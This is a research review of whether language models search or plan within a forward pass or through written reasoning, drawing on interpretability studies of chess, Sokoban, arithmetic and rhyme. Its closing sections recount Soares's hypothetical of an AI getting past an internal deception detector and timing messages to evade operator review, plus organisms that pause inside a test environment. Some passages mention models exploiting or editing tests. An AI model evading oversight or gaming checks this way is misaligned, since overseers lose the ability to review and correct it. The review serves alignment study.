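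Experiments on small problems agree with the theory. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested transformers on four arithmetic problems. They concluded that for the three inherently serial problems, transformers could represent the correct function only by using a chain of thought. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue that mathematical reasoning, physical simulation and sequential decision-making include inherently serial problems.

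*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that when chains are at least as long as the input, letting their length grow even slightly faster with input length allows a transformer to solve new problems. For example, some problems with inputs of length n can be solved with about n^1.01 tokens but not with any fixed multiple of n. The theorem does not cover chains shorter than the input, which are common when a model reasons briefly about a long document.

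All of these results need care when applied to real models. As of August 2026, nobody had proved that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, so the general argument against planning in one pass still relied on a conjecture. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites narrower limits on multi-layer transformers, which Chen and colleagues proved in 2024 without relying on a conjecture. It also cites the finding that the success rate of Codex, OpenAI's 2021 coding model, fell by a factor of two to three with each operation added to a chain of text manipulations. This is consistent with a limit on serial computation, but Codex wrote its programs over many passes and may have failed for other reasons.

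The theorems also concern what happens as text length grows without limit, but real models read texts of limited length. For any fixed length, a shallow circuit can give every answer by using a large enough lookup table. And a proof that some setting of the weights can run an algorithm does not show that training will find that setting.

### Ten bits per token

The lookup-table post still expresses doubt that language models can search well by writing and rereading text. General-purpose search seems to need deep serial computation on a model of the world, but each pass sends only one token back to the start of the network, which the post estimates at about ten bits. The post suggests that search might be possible under this token bottleneck but "very annoying".

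Critics replied that later passes can also read earlier internal states. For example, if an early layer computes a decision, later layers at every following position can use it directly, even if the decision never appears in the text.

The description of the transformer's structure in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) largely settles this part of the dispute. A token carries at most the base-2 logarithm of the vocabulary size, or about 16 bits for a vocabulary of 50,000. The model also keeps its earlier internal states, but they are "depth-frozen", because only higher layers can read a state from a given layer. In a model with 96 layers, a result from layer 60 of one pass is available to layers 61 to 96 of the next. It can reach layer 1 for another full round of processing only if the model writes it out as tokens.

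So the critics are right that earlier states give each new pass a large store of partial results. But the post is right about depth, because a thousand passes through GPT-3 that communicated only through those states would still have no more than 96 layers of dependent steps. If the passes also communicated through text, they could carry out about eight million steps in sequence.

One critic noted that human short-term memory is narrow too. The author guessed that people hold much more than ten bits in mind, closer to one of a model's hidden vectors (the lists of numbers inside the network) than to a single token. The critic thought the difference was less than a factor of ten. The difference may not matter much, because each pass adds only ten bits but can read the earlier text. A plan of a thousand tokens gives the next pass about 10,000 bits to read, much as a person doing long division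 can look back at the steps on paper.

The Turing machine proof supports the critics. Each step of the machine passes on only a few bits, yet a long enough chain can run any algorithm, so a narrow channel slows search but doesn't make it impossible. In the twenty-step example where a poor opening unlocks a large reward, trying all four openings meant scoring about 300 options. If a model spent ten tokens on each, the search would take about 3,000 tokens, which current models can easily write. Examining a trillion sequences would be impractical for the model, but it would take a conventional program a great deal of computation too.

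Whether models learn to use their text this well depends on training. A commenter on *Why the Architecture of LLMs Makes Them Bad at Deep Thinking* believed that chain of thought can probably make up for shallow passes if models get enough training in how to use it. If it can't, the commenter expected companies to turn to networks that feed their internal states back into themselves.

### Reasoning in hidden vectors

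Some researchers have already built such networks. One method is to feed the final hidden vector of each pass back in as the next input, without choosing a token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that the depth between readable steps is then the depth of one pass multiplied by the number of hidden steps. For a model of GPT-3's size, a thousand hidden steps would give a depth of about eight million, the same total as a thousand written tokens but without any readable text in between.

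Wang and colleagues combine the two methods. Their model still writes ordinary tokens, but each pass also receives the previous pass's final hidden vector, so one pass's results can return to the bottom layer without being reduced to a token. With a billion parameters, the model matched or approached standard models trained on roughly 1.5 times as much text, and it often reasoned in fewer tokens. Widening the token bottleneck thus helped moderately, which suggests that the bottleneck does limit models but that they can mostly work around it.

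Another method, described in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish et al., 2025), applies the same block of layers repeatedly before each token. According to the post on Astra, that paper's model has 3.5 billion parameters and can run 64 loops. Fortune (September 2026) covered reports that OpenAI had used a looped design in Astra, then its newest model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the company's leading models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

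A few loops are not a radical change. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, notes that looping adds hidden computation before each token, just as extra layers do. But a modest increase in depth can matter. The post on Astra cites experiments in which models with 1.3 times as many layers could do tasks twice as long without writing down any reasoning, where a task's length is the time it takes people. If that trend held, doubling the layers would allow tasks about six times as long. The post's author, who worked on those experiments, is not very confident in the figure and expects loops to help less than new layers.

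Depth figures for newer designs also depend on what counts as a readable step. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, writes many tokens at once and revises them over several rounds. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* that its hidden depth is 28.6 times that of a comparable ordinary model if people can't read the states it passes between rounds, but only 1.1 times if they can.

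These designs make it harder to distinguish a circuit from a chain. A looped network could run many short computations in sequence before writing a single token, so a long search could take place inside what the lookup-table post would count as one circuit.

### Whether strong optimization needs a chain

Strong Goodharting does not require chaining, even though a single pass has limited depth. In the three-output example, choosing the best of 19 samples by a flawed proxy left true quality lower than no selection. A network could find the highest of 19 scores in five rounds of comparison, so one pass would be enough if the network could represent the candidates side by side and had learned a quick way to estimate the proxy. A network that recalls an extreme trick from training needs even less computation.

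If the usual conjectures are right, a model needs chaining when the optimization depends on a long calculation that training has not already done. Making a plan whose early steps help only through their effect on much later ones can require such a calculation. The model then has to write down its intermediate results, loop through its layers, or use an outside program to search. So the lookup-table post is well supported if its claim is that current models cannot invent elaborate new plans in one pass, but less so if its claim is that one pass cannot optimize a proxy harmfully.

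A long chain of circuits can also fit within a single pass. If a typical circuit took four layers, a 96-layer network could run 24 in a row before outputting a token. That would be enough for a little lookahead, and it fits the critic's picture of many short circuits in series.

### When a chain is already an optimizer

A model can carry out a search in simple steps. It writes down one plan, proposes another, judges which better meets a stated goal, keeps the winner and repeats. No circuit has to handle more than two plans at a time, and each comparison might take a single pass. After a thousand rounds, the model has chosen the best of 1,001 plans, to the extent that its judgements were accurate and consistent.

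That chain is a single optimizer. It comes close to meeting the 2019 definition of an optimizer from Hubinger and colleagues, which requires an explicit objective and an internal search. A goal written in the text is about as explicit as an objective can be. The search is internal only if the text counts as part of the system, but counting it seems reasonable because the later passes depend on the text as much as on anything in the network.

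The comparison must determine what the model does. A model might settle on a plan in its first few layers and then write a comparison that justifies it, so the text would describe a search that never happened. The model must also judge every pair of plans by the same standard. If it judged one pair by speed and the next by elegance, the winner might not be especially good by either standard.

Trying one strategy after another is a borderline case, though the lookup-table post takes it as a sign of shallow selection. A model that proposes programs until one passes the tests is searching over options and judging them all by one standard, even if that standard is only pass or fail. The search is crude because a failed attempt does little to improve the next, but it can still find an exploit in the tests if the model proposes one before it proposes an honest solution.

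By contrast, if each step in a chain only responds to the previous step's output, the steps share no standard, and calling the chain a single optimizer would make the term meaningless. For example, a model might fix whichever error message appears next without checking whether the program is getting better.

An optimizer that exists only in a chain of text may also be temporary, since it can take its goal from a user's request and disappear when the task ends. The older worry is that training produces a mesa-optimizer, with its own objective built into the network. That worry applies more directly if the weights supply the standard for comparing plans. For example, a model might have learned to always favour the plan most likely to satisfy a grader, whatever the user asked for. It would then carry out its search in the text, one short step at a time, but its objective would stay in the network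 from one task to the next.

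## What has been found inside trained networks

Since behaviour alone cannot show whether a network runs a search, researchers also examine its activations, the numbers that its neurons produce for a given input. They can train a probe, a small classifier, to predict some fact, such as the next chess move, from the activations. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. To find out what the network uses, researchers switch off a part of it or patch that part, which means replacing its activations with those from a different input. If the output changes, the network was using that part.

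### Rules of thumb for Othello and arithmetic

Early support for the lookup-table picture came from OthelloGPT, a transformer with eight layers and 25 million parameters that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. Nobody showed it a board, but probes can read the position of the pieces from its activations. Researchers who analyzed the network in 2024 concluded that it probably works out the position with many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. Of the 1,036 relevant arrangements of pieces that make a move legal, about 75% had a neuron that detected them almost perfectly. Some rules misfired, and later layers corrected the mistakes. About once in 10,000 predictions, the network's first choice was an illegal move, which a simple program following Othello's rules would never choose.

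The researchers could not rule out a compact algorithm working alongside the rules. OthelloGPT also has only eight layers, which leaves little room for a step-by-step method, since replaying a game takes up to 60 steps in sequence. Even an ordinary program for checking legal moves runs as a long series of local checks. If a computer made all the checks at once, they would look like many unrelated rules, and the algorithm behind them would be hard to see.

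Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found a similar arrangement in four language models with about 6 to 70 billion parameters. They used patching to find the circuit that handles problems such as 226 − 68. In Llama3-8B, the model they studied most closely, the circuit alone reproduced 96% of the full model's performance. The circuit needed only about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, and most of them responded to a simple pattern in the numbers. For example, one neuron fires when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and others fire when the first number is even. Each adds a little to the score of the correct answer, directly or through later layers, and together they give 158 the highest score. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to such a pattern.

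Switching off every neuron of one type cut accuracy on the problems that type covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Each problem draws on several heuristics, so accuracy did not collapse. The problems the model got wrong had slightly more heuristics on average than the ones it got right, but these pushed less strongly towards the right answer.

Llama3-8B reads any number up to 1,000 as a single token, which makes it hard to use the digit-by-digit methods taught at school. Nikankin and colleagues warn that a model that reads numbers one digit at a time might work differently.

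In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues studied a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model runs two calculations in parallel. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other works out the last digit, using a feature that acts as an addition-table entry for numbers ending in 6 and 9, whose sum ends in 5. Together they yield 95. When the researchers prompted the model to explain how it got the answer, the explanation it produced was the school method of carrying the one.

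The same table entry was also active outside written sums, when the model predicted the end time of an astronomical measurement, the next figure in a column of costs, and the year in a journal citation. In the citation, the model was in effect adding the volume number to the year before the journal's founding. When the researchers swapped the entry for the one that adds 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence for the composable circuits that the lookup-table post describes. It also shows a difficulty with aligning circuits one at a time, because removing this entry to change the model's arithmetic would also change its citations.

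Claude 3.5 Haiku can also run short circuits in series within one pass. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it first activated features for Texas and then features for Austin. Replacing the Texas features with those for California made it answer "Sacramento". The model used a stored association from Dallas straight to Austin alongside this two-step route. The critic who expected several short circuits inside each pass was therefore right about this case.

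Such chains may not get much longer on harder problems. Csordás and colleagues found that the later layers of language models contribute less, and that the depth of processing did not change with the complexity of the input. When they compared models of different depths, the best-matching layers were at the same relative position. This suggests that a deeper model mostly spreads the same computation over more layers. That is hard to reconcile with the experiments in which models with 1.3 times as many layers could do tasks twice as long without written reasoning. Perhaps the extra layers make each step more reliable without adding many steps, but neither result settles this.

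### Look-ahead in a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) provided the first detailed evidence of look-ahead in a network not built for research. The network came from Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on neural networks, which normally combines a network with a hand-written tree search. The researchers removed the search and examined only the network that proposes moves, which has 15 layers and 109 million parameters. With a single pass per move, this network still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

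The researchers wanted positions that simple rules would not solve. They started with 900,000 puzzles and discarded those that a weaker network could solve and those that Leela got wrong, which left about 22,500. In each one, the best first move leads to a known reply and a known third move. Leela handles each square of the board as a separate token, so the researchers could patch one square at a time.

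Patching the square where the third move would land, in the tenth layer, reduced the odds of the correct first move by an amount equivalent to its probability falling from 50% to 13%. Apart from the squares with an obvious role, no other square had nearly as large an effect. One attention head (a component that moves information between positions) often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Switching off that single connection, out of about 1.5 million, did serious damage in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could read the third move from the activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained copy of the network.

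This is look-ahead, but Jenner and colleagues did not test whether Leela compares several lines of play, as a search would. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that Leela considers more than one line. The network could process positions up to seven moves ahead, though how it looked ahead varied greatly with the position.

Leela's network was trained to match the choices of a tree search, which is amortized optimization in Millidge's terms. It nevertheless learned to do some looking ahead of its own, which suggests that amortized and direct optimization can mix inside one forward pass.

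But look-ahead does not always decide the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that Leela would have made at each layer. In many puzzles, a middle layer had the correct move but the final output did not. They repeated the earlier tests on 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and found that the look-ahead was working normally. But the later layers increasingly favoured safe play, and 87% of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice. Pushing the activations away from safe play recovered 71.7% of the solutions.

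Leela also has a separate output that estimates who will win, and in 97% of the forgotten puzzles it rated the correct move above the move the network chose. A single optimizer would have ranked the moves by one standard and taken the best. Leela's network is closer to the early stages of Ruthenis's toy model, in which heuristics can override a search. The result is also relevant to Goodharting because the network's habits suppress a more aggressive calculation in these puzzles. This makes the network do worse on its training objective, since the training target would have put almost all its weight on the correct move.

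### Plans in Sokoban networks

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares in a small maze. A careless push can make the level unsolvable, so it helps to plan ahead. Several groups have studied recurrent networks that learned the game by reinforcement learning. These networks feed their internal state back into themselves. Their designers gave them no planning procedure or model of how the boxes move.

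*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports an internal plan that predicted the network's actions about 50 steps ahead. The plan became longer and better over the first few steps of a level. At the start of some levels the network also paced in circles, a behavior that training rewarded and that gave it more time to compute before committing to a push. The researchers also extended the network to much larger puzzles than those it had trained on.

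Two studies in 2025 explained more of the mechanism. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) altered the plans inside such a network, and its behaviour changed to match. The network's planning resembled a search that runs from both ends at once, with many paths growing in parallel. During training, the plans appeared at about the same time as the network began to play better when given extra time to compute.

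Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, partly reverse-engineered the search. The network keeps a separate grid of numbers for each direction. A high number on a square means the network will push a box on that square in that direction. Small sets of weights extend the paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Negative numbers on obstacles block a path.

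Each of these extension rules is about as short and local as a circuit can be, but the network applies them repeatedly to every square and produces a plan dozens of moves long. The Sokoban network therefore fits both accounts, because it is a collection of short circuits that produce something like a search when chained. It can chain them without generating text because it can loop. It has little opportunity to Goodhart, since the puzzle defines success exactly and the only available actions are moves in a maze.

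### Learned optimizers in small transformers

Small transformers that predict artificial sequences are the networks that most literally contain a learned optimizer. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) generated sequences of observations from simple simulated systems, each with its own hidden rule. A transformer had to predict each observation from the earlier ones. To do well, it had to work out the rule from those earlier observations.

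The researchers proposed that the transformer fits a small model of its own as it reads. If that inner model multiplies each observation s by a table of numbers Φ to predict the next one, then its total error is

L(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖sᵢ₊₁ − Φsᵢ‖²

where the sum runs over the observations so far. They proved that one simplified attention layer can perform one step of gradient descent on this error. More layers can get closer to the best possible Φ.

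The construction requires each position to hold two successive observations side by side, and the early layers of trained transformers learned to do this. Across a range of artificial tasks, the researchers found that later layers then carried out an optimization of this kind. It came from ordinary training to predict the next item, with no objective that called for an optimizer.

This answers Millidge's doubt about direct optimization inside a forward pass, at least for an easy kind of problem. The error has a single lowest point, and gradient descent can approach it in a few steps without branching or backtracking. The inner objective is also nearly the same as the training objective, and the optimizer makes predictions instead of choosing actions, so it is not the dangerous kind of mesa-optimizer.

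### Planning inside language models

Planning helps a language model write rhyming verse, because the last word of a line limits what can come before it. Lindsey and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. It then wrote a line ending in "rabbit". The planned word also influenced earlier words in the line, such as the "like" in "like a starving rabbit".

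The researchers tested this by interfering with the plan. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead. When they injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. The interference worked only at the line break, where the model does its planning. They found planned words in about half the poems they examined. In the others, the model may have chosen the rhyme without planning it, or their tools may have missed the plan.

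A language model can choose a goal several words ahead, represent more than one candidate, and work backwards from the one it picks. But choosing between two rhymes takes only one bit of optimization, and nobody has shown that the model simulates whole lines and compares them. A store of circuits could plan this way, with one circuit producing candidate rhymes and others steering towards them.

Behavioural tests suggest that language models can plan only a few steps ahead without writing the steps out. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) measures this with graph problems. Without worked examples, Qwen3-8B managed a depth of three steps and GPT-4o a depth of four. At a depth of five, GPT-4o and all the Qwen models scored about as well as guessing. Worked examples helped at shallow depths, but even with them, only the newer GPT-5.4 of the models tested got past five, and it failed at eight. The size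 of the graph did not explain the failures. These limits apply to one kind of problem and rise as models improve, but they are much lower than the roughly 50 steps in the Sokoban network's plans.

### Search in written reasoning

A chain of thought could remove that limit if the model acts on what it writes. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, tested this with four-in-a-row, a game where two players try to line up four pieces on a 4-by-9 board. They chose it because models are less likely to have memorized it than chess. After a tournament among 27 models, they turned 9,696 reasoning traces from the 14 models whose full reasoning was available into search trees. Each tree records the moves the model considered, the replies it expected, and so on.

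Models that searched more won more often. GPT-OSS-120B played better at a higher reasoning setting than at a lower one, with the same weights. But on average, models looked only 1 to 3.5 moves ahead, counting each player's turn as a move, while earlier work put human players of the same game at 4 to 6. Considering more first moves was associated with winning, and once the researchers accounted for that, looking further ahead made no measurable difference.

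They then asked which parts of the tree determined the choice. They wrote several formulas to predict a model's move, all of which scored positions using the same features, such as how many pieces each side has in a row. One formula scored the positions at the ends of the tree and worked back to the first move, assuming both sides played their best moves. A "myopic" formula scored only the position right after each first move. The myopic formula predicted the moves better for every model they could fit. When the two formulas disagreed, only the myopic one was right 1,236 times, and only the full-tree one was right 512 times.

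An experiment on three models pointed the same way. The researchers deleted paragraphs from a model's reasoning and had the model choose again.

| What remained of the reasoning about the chosen move | How often the move changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% to 60% |
| Only paragraphs on the move and its immediate consequences | 2.5% to 4.5% |
| Those paragraphs and the deeper look-ahead | 2.1% to 3.7% |

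Deleting the longest discussion of a rejected move changed the models' choice in about 1% of cases or fewer. So the models relied on their written reasoning, but hardly at all on the deeper parts of it. However, a paragraph about immediate consequences might contain a verdict that the model reached by looking further ahead. The success of the myopic formula makes this less likely to be the whole explanation.

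Chen and colleagues suggest several reasons for the shallowness. Attention may be poor at collecting values from a tree scattered over a long text, or the models may have learned to respond to obvious threats. Ignoring distant positions may also be sensible if the model often gets them wrong.

The result partly supports each side of the dispute about Goodharting. The best-fitting formula scores every candidate by one standard and favours the highest, so the chain behaves like a single optimizer, much like best-of-n sampling over first moves. But it is short-sighted. Like the twenty-step chain that always took the best immediate score, it will tend to miss plans that begin badly. The evidence comes from one game, and from models whose full reasoning is published. The leading proprietary models in the tournament returned only summaries, so the researchers left them out of this analysis.

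### Why circuits are awkward units

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that a network contains a definite set of circuits, as both accounts imply it does. The researchers used a standard test on GPT-2, in which the model must identify which of two people in a sentence receives something. Using a method that penalizes overlap between circuits, they found two that each got every example right with the rest of the network switched off. One had 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, and they shared only 96, or 4.1% of all the distinct connections in the two circuits.

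The researchers then found 20 good circuits for this task, with less and less in common. One had just three connections, and even those were not essential, because the method could still find other working circuits after any one of them was removed. The researchers argue that superposition makes this likely, because the number of possible subnetworks grows enormously with a network's size.

When they removed the first circuit and left everything else on, accuracy fell to 46%, although about 93% of the second circuit's connections were still in place. So a circuit that can do the task alone does not necessarily take over when another fails. The remaining connections can interfere with it, or the few connections that the circuits share may matter a great deal.

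Circuits that look different may also be different descriptions of one mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five small models, using a task in which the model copies a token from earlier in a sequence. Circuits for rare tokens looked different from circuits for common ones, but each kind worked on the other's tokens. In all but the smallest model, a shared core achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers conclude that the extraction method picks one of many equivalent subnetworks each time it runs. As a check, they trained small networks that used two separate mechanisms, and their tests distinguished the two.

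These two results partly agree, since in both a list of connections fails to identify a unique mechanism. They differ on whether there is an underlying common core, but they come from different tasks and methods.

The size of the parts matters too. Li and Subramani found that disabling one task's circuit harmed other tasks about as much as the task itself when the circuits were made of whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, the large components of each layer. When they built circuits from single neurons, the results nearly reversed.

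| Measure, with one of their two methods | Large components | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Typical share of one example's circuit that recurs across the task | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost on a task from disabling its own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Large components are stable across examples but are used in every task. Neurons are specific to a task, but which ones are used varies from example to example. Circuits made of features behaved much like circuits made of neurons in the one model where this was tested. The choice of method also made a surprisingly large difference. Circuits found by two methods for the same task overlapped by 23%, while circuits found by one of those methods for two different tasks overlapped by 56%.

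Researchers have started to score how selectively a circuit can be removed. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) measures how much removing a circuit damages its own task and subtracts the damage to other tasks, so a circuit doesn't score high if removing it breaks the whole model. A developer who wanted to delete a harmful circuit would need it to score high even on inputs that nobody had tested.

These findings weaken the argument that relies on counting circuits and checking each one, though they don't show that models lack short computations. If twenty nearly separate subnetworks can do one task, it is unclear whether the store has one entry for that task or twenty. The claim that a single short circuit cannot Goodhart strongly is also hard to test if researchers can draw a circuit's boundary in many ways. Limits on depth are a firmer basis for that claim because they don't depend on where one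 circuit ends and another begins.

### What the methods are likely to miss

Simple heuristics are easier to find than a search process spread over many components, because a researcher can plot when a neuron fires and see a pattern. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined their types of heuristic by patterns people can recognise. The neurons that fitted none of the types showed no clear pattern, and some may be part of a more complex mechanism.

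Researchers usually need to know what a search would look like before they can find one. The work on Leela depended on puzzles with a known solution and on a network that keeps each square separate. When a language model plans a piece of software, nobody has a list of the plans it might be evaluating or knows where it would store them.

The tools also miss some mechanisms. Lindsey and colleagues replaced parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku with 30 million features that are easier to interpret, and traced how these affect one another. They took the model's attention patterns as given, so their method cannot explain how those patterns are computed. In one example, a step in finding the opposite of "small" seemed to work by changing attention, and their tracing missed it. A selector that picks circuits could also work by changing attention, and the tracing could miss it for the same reason. They got satisfying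 insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their published cases as a biased sample.

The evidence is also biased toward finding planning. Planning helps far more in chess and Sokoban than in most text, and Jenner and colleagues deliberately kept the puzzles on which look-ahead was most likely. Their results show that a network can learn to look ahead, but not how often it does so in ordinary positions.

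The age and size of the models also limit the conclusions. The 2026 work on overlapping circuits mostly used models with at most 4 billion parameters. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most capable model in these studies of internal mechanisms, dates from October 2024 and was tested on short prompts, not long tasks with tools. Evidence that a network has learned to search carries over to larger models better than evidence that one has not. If gradient descent can build a planner in a small Sokoban network, it can presumably build one in a larger network where planning is useful. But a failure to plan at one size may disappear at the next. GPT-5.4, for example, got past the depth at which GPT-4o's answers were no better than guesses.

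## Whether well-behaved circuits make a well-behaved chain

The lookup-table post proposes that developers could make a model safe by checking its circuits and deleting or weakening the bad ones. This assumes that a model is aligned if each of its circuits is aligned, which can be false if a chain of circuits produces results that none of them could produce alone.

### What an aligned circuit could be

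Some circuits might be good or bad in themselves. A circuit that inserts an insult whenever a user misspells a word would be bad wherever it operated. But readers of the post asked what alignment could mean for a circuit that adds numbers or recalls a fact. The addition-table entry in Claude 3.5 Haiku helps with columns of costs and journal citations, and it would help just as well with a forged invoice.

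One could instead judge a circuit by its effect on the rest of the model, and call it aligned if it improves the model's behaviour on average across the training situations. Gradient descent applies roughly this test, using reward as a proxy for good behaviour. But whether a circuit counts as aligned then depends on the other circuits. For example, a circuit that suggests editing a test file is useful in a model that edits only faulty tests, but harmful if the model also has a circuit that treats every failing test as faulty.

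The post's author mostly treats a whole forward pass as one circuit, but this doesn't remove the difficulty. Whether a pass should output the word "delete" depends on the text before it, so developers would have to check each circuit together with all the texts it might continue.

### Why safe parts do not guarantee a safe whole

Wentworth argues that interpretability, tool-like behaviour and alignment do not automatically carry over from parts to wholes. For example, Wentworth understands how transistors form a processor, how a processor runs code, and how to write and train a neural network in that code. Every piece and every connection between pieces is understandable, but Wentworth still doesn't know what is going on inside the trained network.

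Transistors are also plainly tools. They do not model people, trick them or try to preserve themselves. But if AI agents are possible, people can build them out of transistors.

On alignment, Wentworth considers an organization whose members all want it to behave well. If they are capable enough to predict how everyone's actions will combine, they can choose actions that make the organization behave well. Members of large human organizations can't do this, because they have different specialties, much of what they know is local, and they can pass on only a little of it. An organization of well-meaning people can therefore do harm.

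Unlike an employee, a short circuit has no representation of the chain it belongs to, so it cannot adjust for its effect on the result. The one case in which Wentworth expects alignment to carry over therefore does not apply to circuits. Confirming that a single logic gate did nothing suspicious throughout a program's run would do almost nothing to prevent the program from behaving maliciously.

The argument shows that aligned parts don't guarantee an aligned whole, but it doesn't show that the whole usually misbehaves. Wentworth thinks the problem gets worse as the number of parts grows. That counts against plans to have ten thousand researchers each interpret one small circuit, and even more against plans that rely on checking millions of circuits separately.

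### How engineers keep the properties of the parts

One commenter replied to Wentworth that people can choose to combine understandable pieces in an understandable way, and that they already do this in very complicated systems. The commenter therefore saw the problem as mostly one of engineering, but worried that equally powerful systems that nobody understands might be much easier to build. Another reader doubted that people understand their existing systems so well, and thought their high-level explanations don't support solid guarantees.

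Wentworth agreed with a summary that narrows the disagreement. According to the summary, a network of aligned components is more likely to be aligned if it is small and its components have good interfaces, meaning they pass results to one another in a clear form and have few unexpected interactions. With good interfaces, even a fairly large network would probably not do something as bad as secretly plotting to kill everyone.

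Engineers design interfaces, but a language model's internal interfaces come from training. Within a pass, circuits share neurons and write to the same running total, so they can easily disturb one another. Between passes, they communicate partly through text. People can read the text, but Wentworth considers natural language a leaky interface. People seldom disagree about what "tree" means, but a client often fails to tell a seller clearly what they want. Similarly, if one step in a chain of thought writes "make the tests pass", later steps can receive that proxy without the user's reason for wanting the tests to pass.

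Another commenter suggested borrowing a method from safety engineering called STPA. Its users diagram a system as a set of controllers, the processes they control and the feedback they receive, and then ask how each controller could make the whole system unsafe. Researchers applying it to a language model would examine whatever selects the circuits and the signals it responds to. The commenter hoped that researchers could one day draw such a diagram for a trained network.

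### Harm from steps that look harmless

In *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), Nate Soares uses a story to describe how safe-looking steps could combine badly. An AI plans experiments for a biology lab run by people. Its developers have trained it against deception, and it has developed an internal detector that shuts down any line of thought resembling the start of a deception.

The AI prepares an unusually long set of instructions for the lab. It then runs a routine check that simplifies a plan and looks for flaws in the simple version. Through this check, the AI finds that longer messages have led to disproportionately longer delays, and it estimates a more than 1% chance of locking up the lab for 200 years. The delays actually occur because the operators read long messages before deciding whether to accept them. The AI cannot work this out directly because its detector blocks thoughts about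 operator review.

The AI treats the blocked thoughts as a malfunction and tries another general technique, translating the problem into an abstract form and solving it there. It represents the lab and its operators as points in a graph, with numbers for how carefully each operator tends to check. A brute-force search then finds that the AI should wait for a particular weekday and send the long message after a dozen or so much shorter ones. This would get the message past the operators, but the detector doesn't fire because it has never been used on graphs.

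Soares's explanation is that deceiving the operators really would serve the AI's objective, and an AI that is good at exploiting useful facts will tend to find some way to exploit this one. Developers can train an AI to avoid direct thoughts of deception without losing much, but training it not to look at problems from new angles would make it much less capable. They also might not see the danger growing, because the AI could develop a technique gradually on many innocent problems before first using it to deceive anyone.

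Soares sees two solutions. Developers could build an AI with goals that deception would not advance, or they could ensure that its ways of thinking never combine to produce deception even when deception would be useful. Soares says the second would take a much deeper understanding of the AI's mind than people expect when they propose simply penalizing deception in training.

The story supports Wentworth's point about parts and wholes, but it doesn't show that a chain can become deceptive without an optimizer. The graph search looks for a path to a stated goal, and the AI's other steps also aim to get the experiments done. The harmless-looking steps set up a search and give it a version of the problem that the safeguard cannot detect.

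*Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* gives an example that needs no planning. In 2000, the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast some simulated organisms replicated. The simulation measured each mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Eventually organisms evolved that recognised the test environment and stopped replicating until they were released. Selection had combined two behaviours, pausing inside the test environment and replicating outside it, into a way of beating the test, though the organisms had no intention of misleading Ofria.

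### Objections to Soares's story

Soares calls the story fanciful and does not expect a real AI to think this way. Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, who commented on a draft, asked why the easiest way around the detector would be a graph search and not something far more mundane. Soares agreed that this was a fair question.

Xu also thought people who want to train AIs not to deceive mostly plan to train them to report their internal workings faithfully, rather than just penalize deception. Soares answered that some researchers at major labs did seem to think a penalty might be enough. He also thought shallow training for faithful reports would run into a similar problem, because an AI can understand its own workings without caring about reporting them.

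Byrnes objected that the AI in the story applies its intelligence to the biology and not to being honest, so honesty is bound to lose. An AI with an equally strong desire to be honest would look for ways in which its plans might mislead people, and would fix them. Competing desires can also coexist. Byrnes's example is an agent that maximizes

log A + log B

where A and B measure its success at two aims. If each is proportional to the effort spent on it, and total effort is fixed, the agent does best by splitting its effort equally. It would never abandon either aim, because the logarithm falls without limit as A or B approaches zero.

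Byrnes did not know how to train such a desire reliably. A commenter doubted that simple rewards would work, because a concrete goal such as inventing nanotechnology is easier to specify than everything that counts as deception. The commenter expected training to produce reflexes against certain thoughts, which a more capable AI would treat as obstacles.

Another participant imagined a business run by people who refuse to break certain rules. Someone suggests describing the company's problem as a graph, searching for a path through it, and committing in advance to hire contractors for whatever steps the search recommends. A colleague says this looks like a way around the rules and wants to check that the path doesn't require the contractors to break them.

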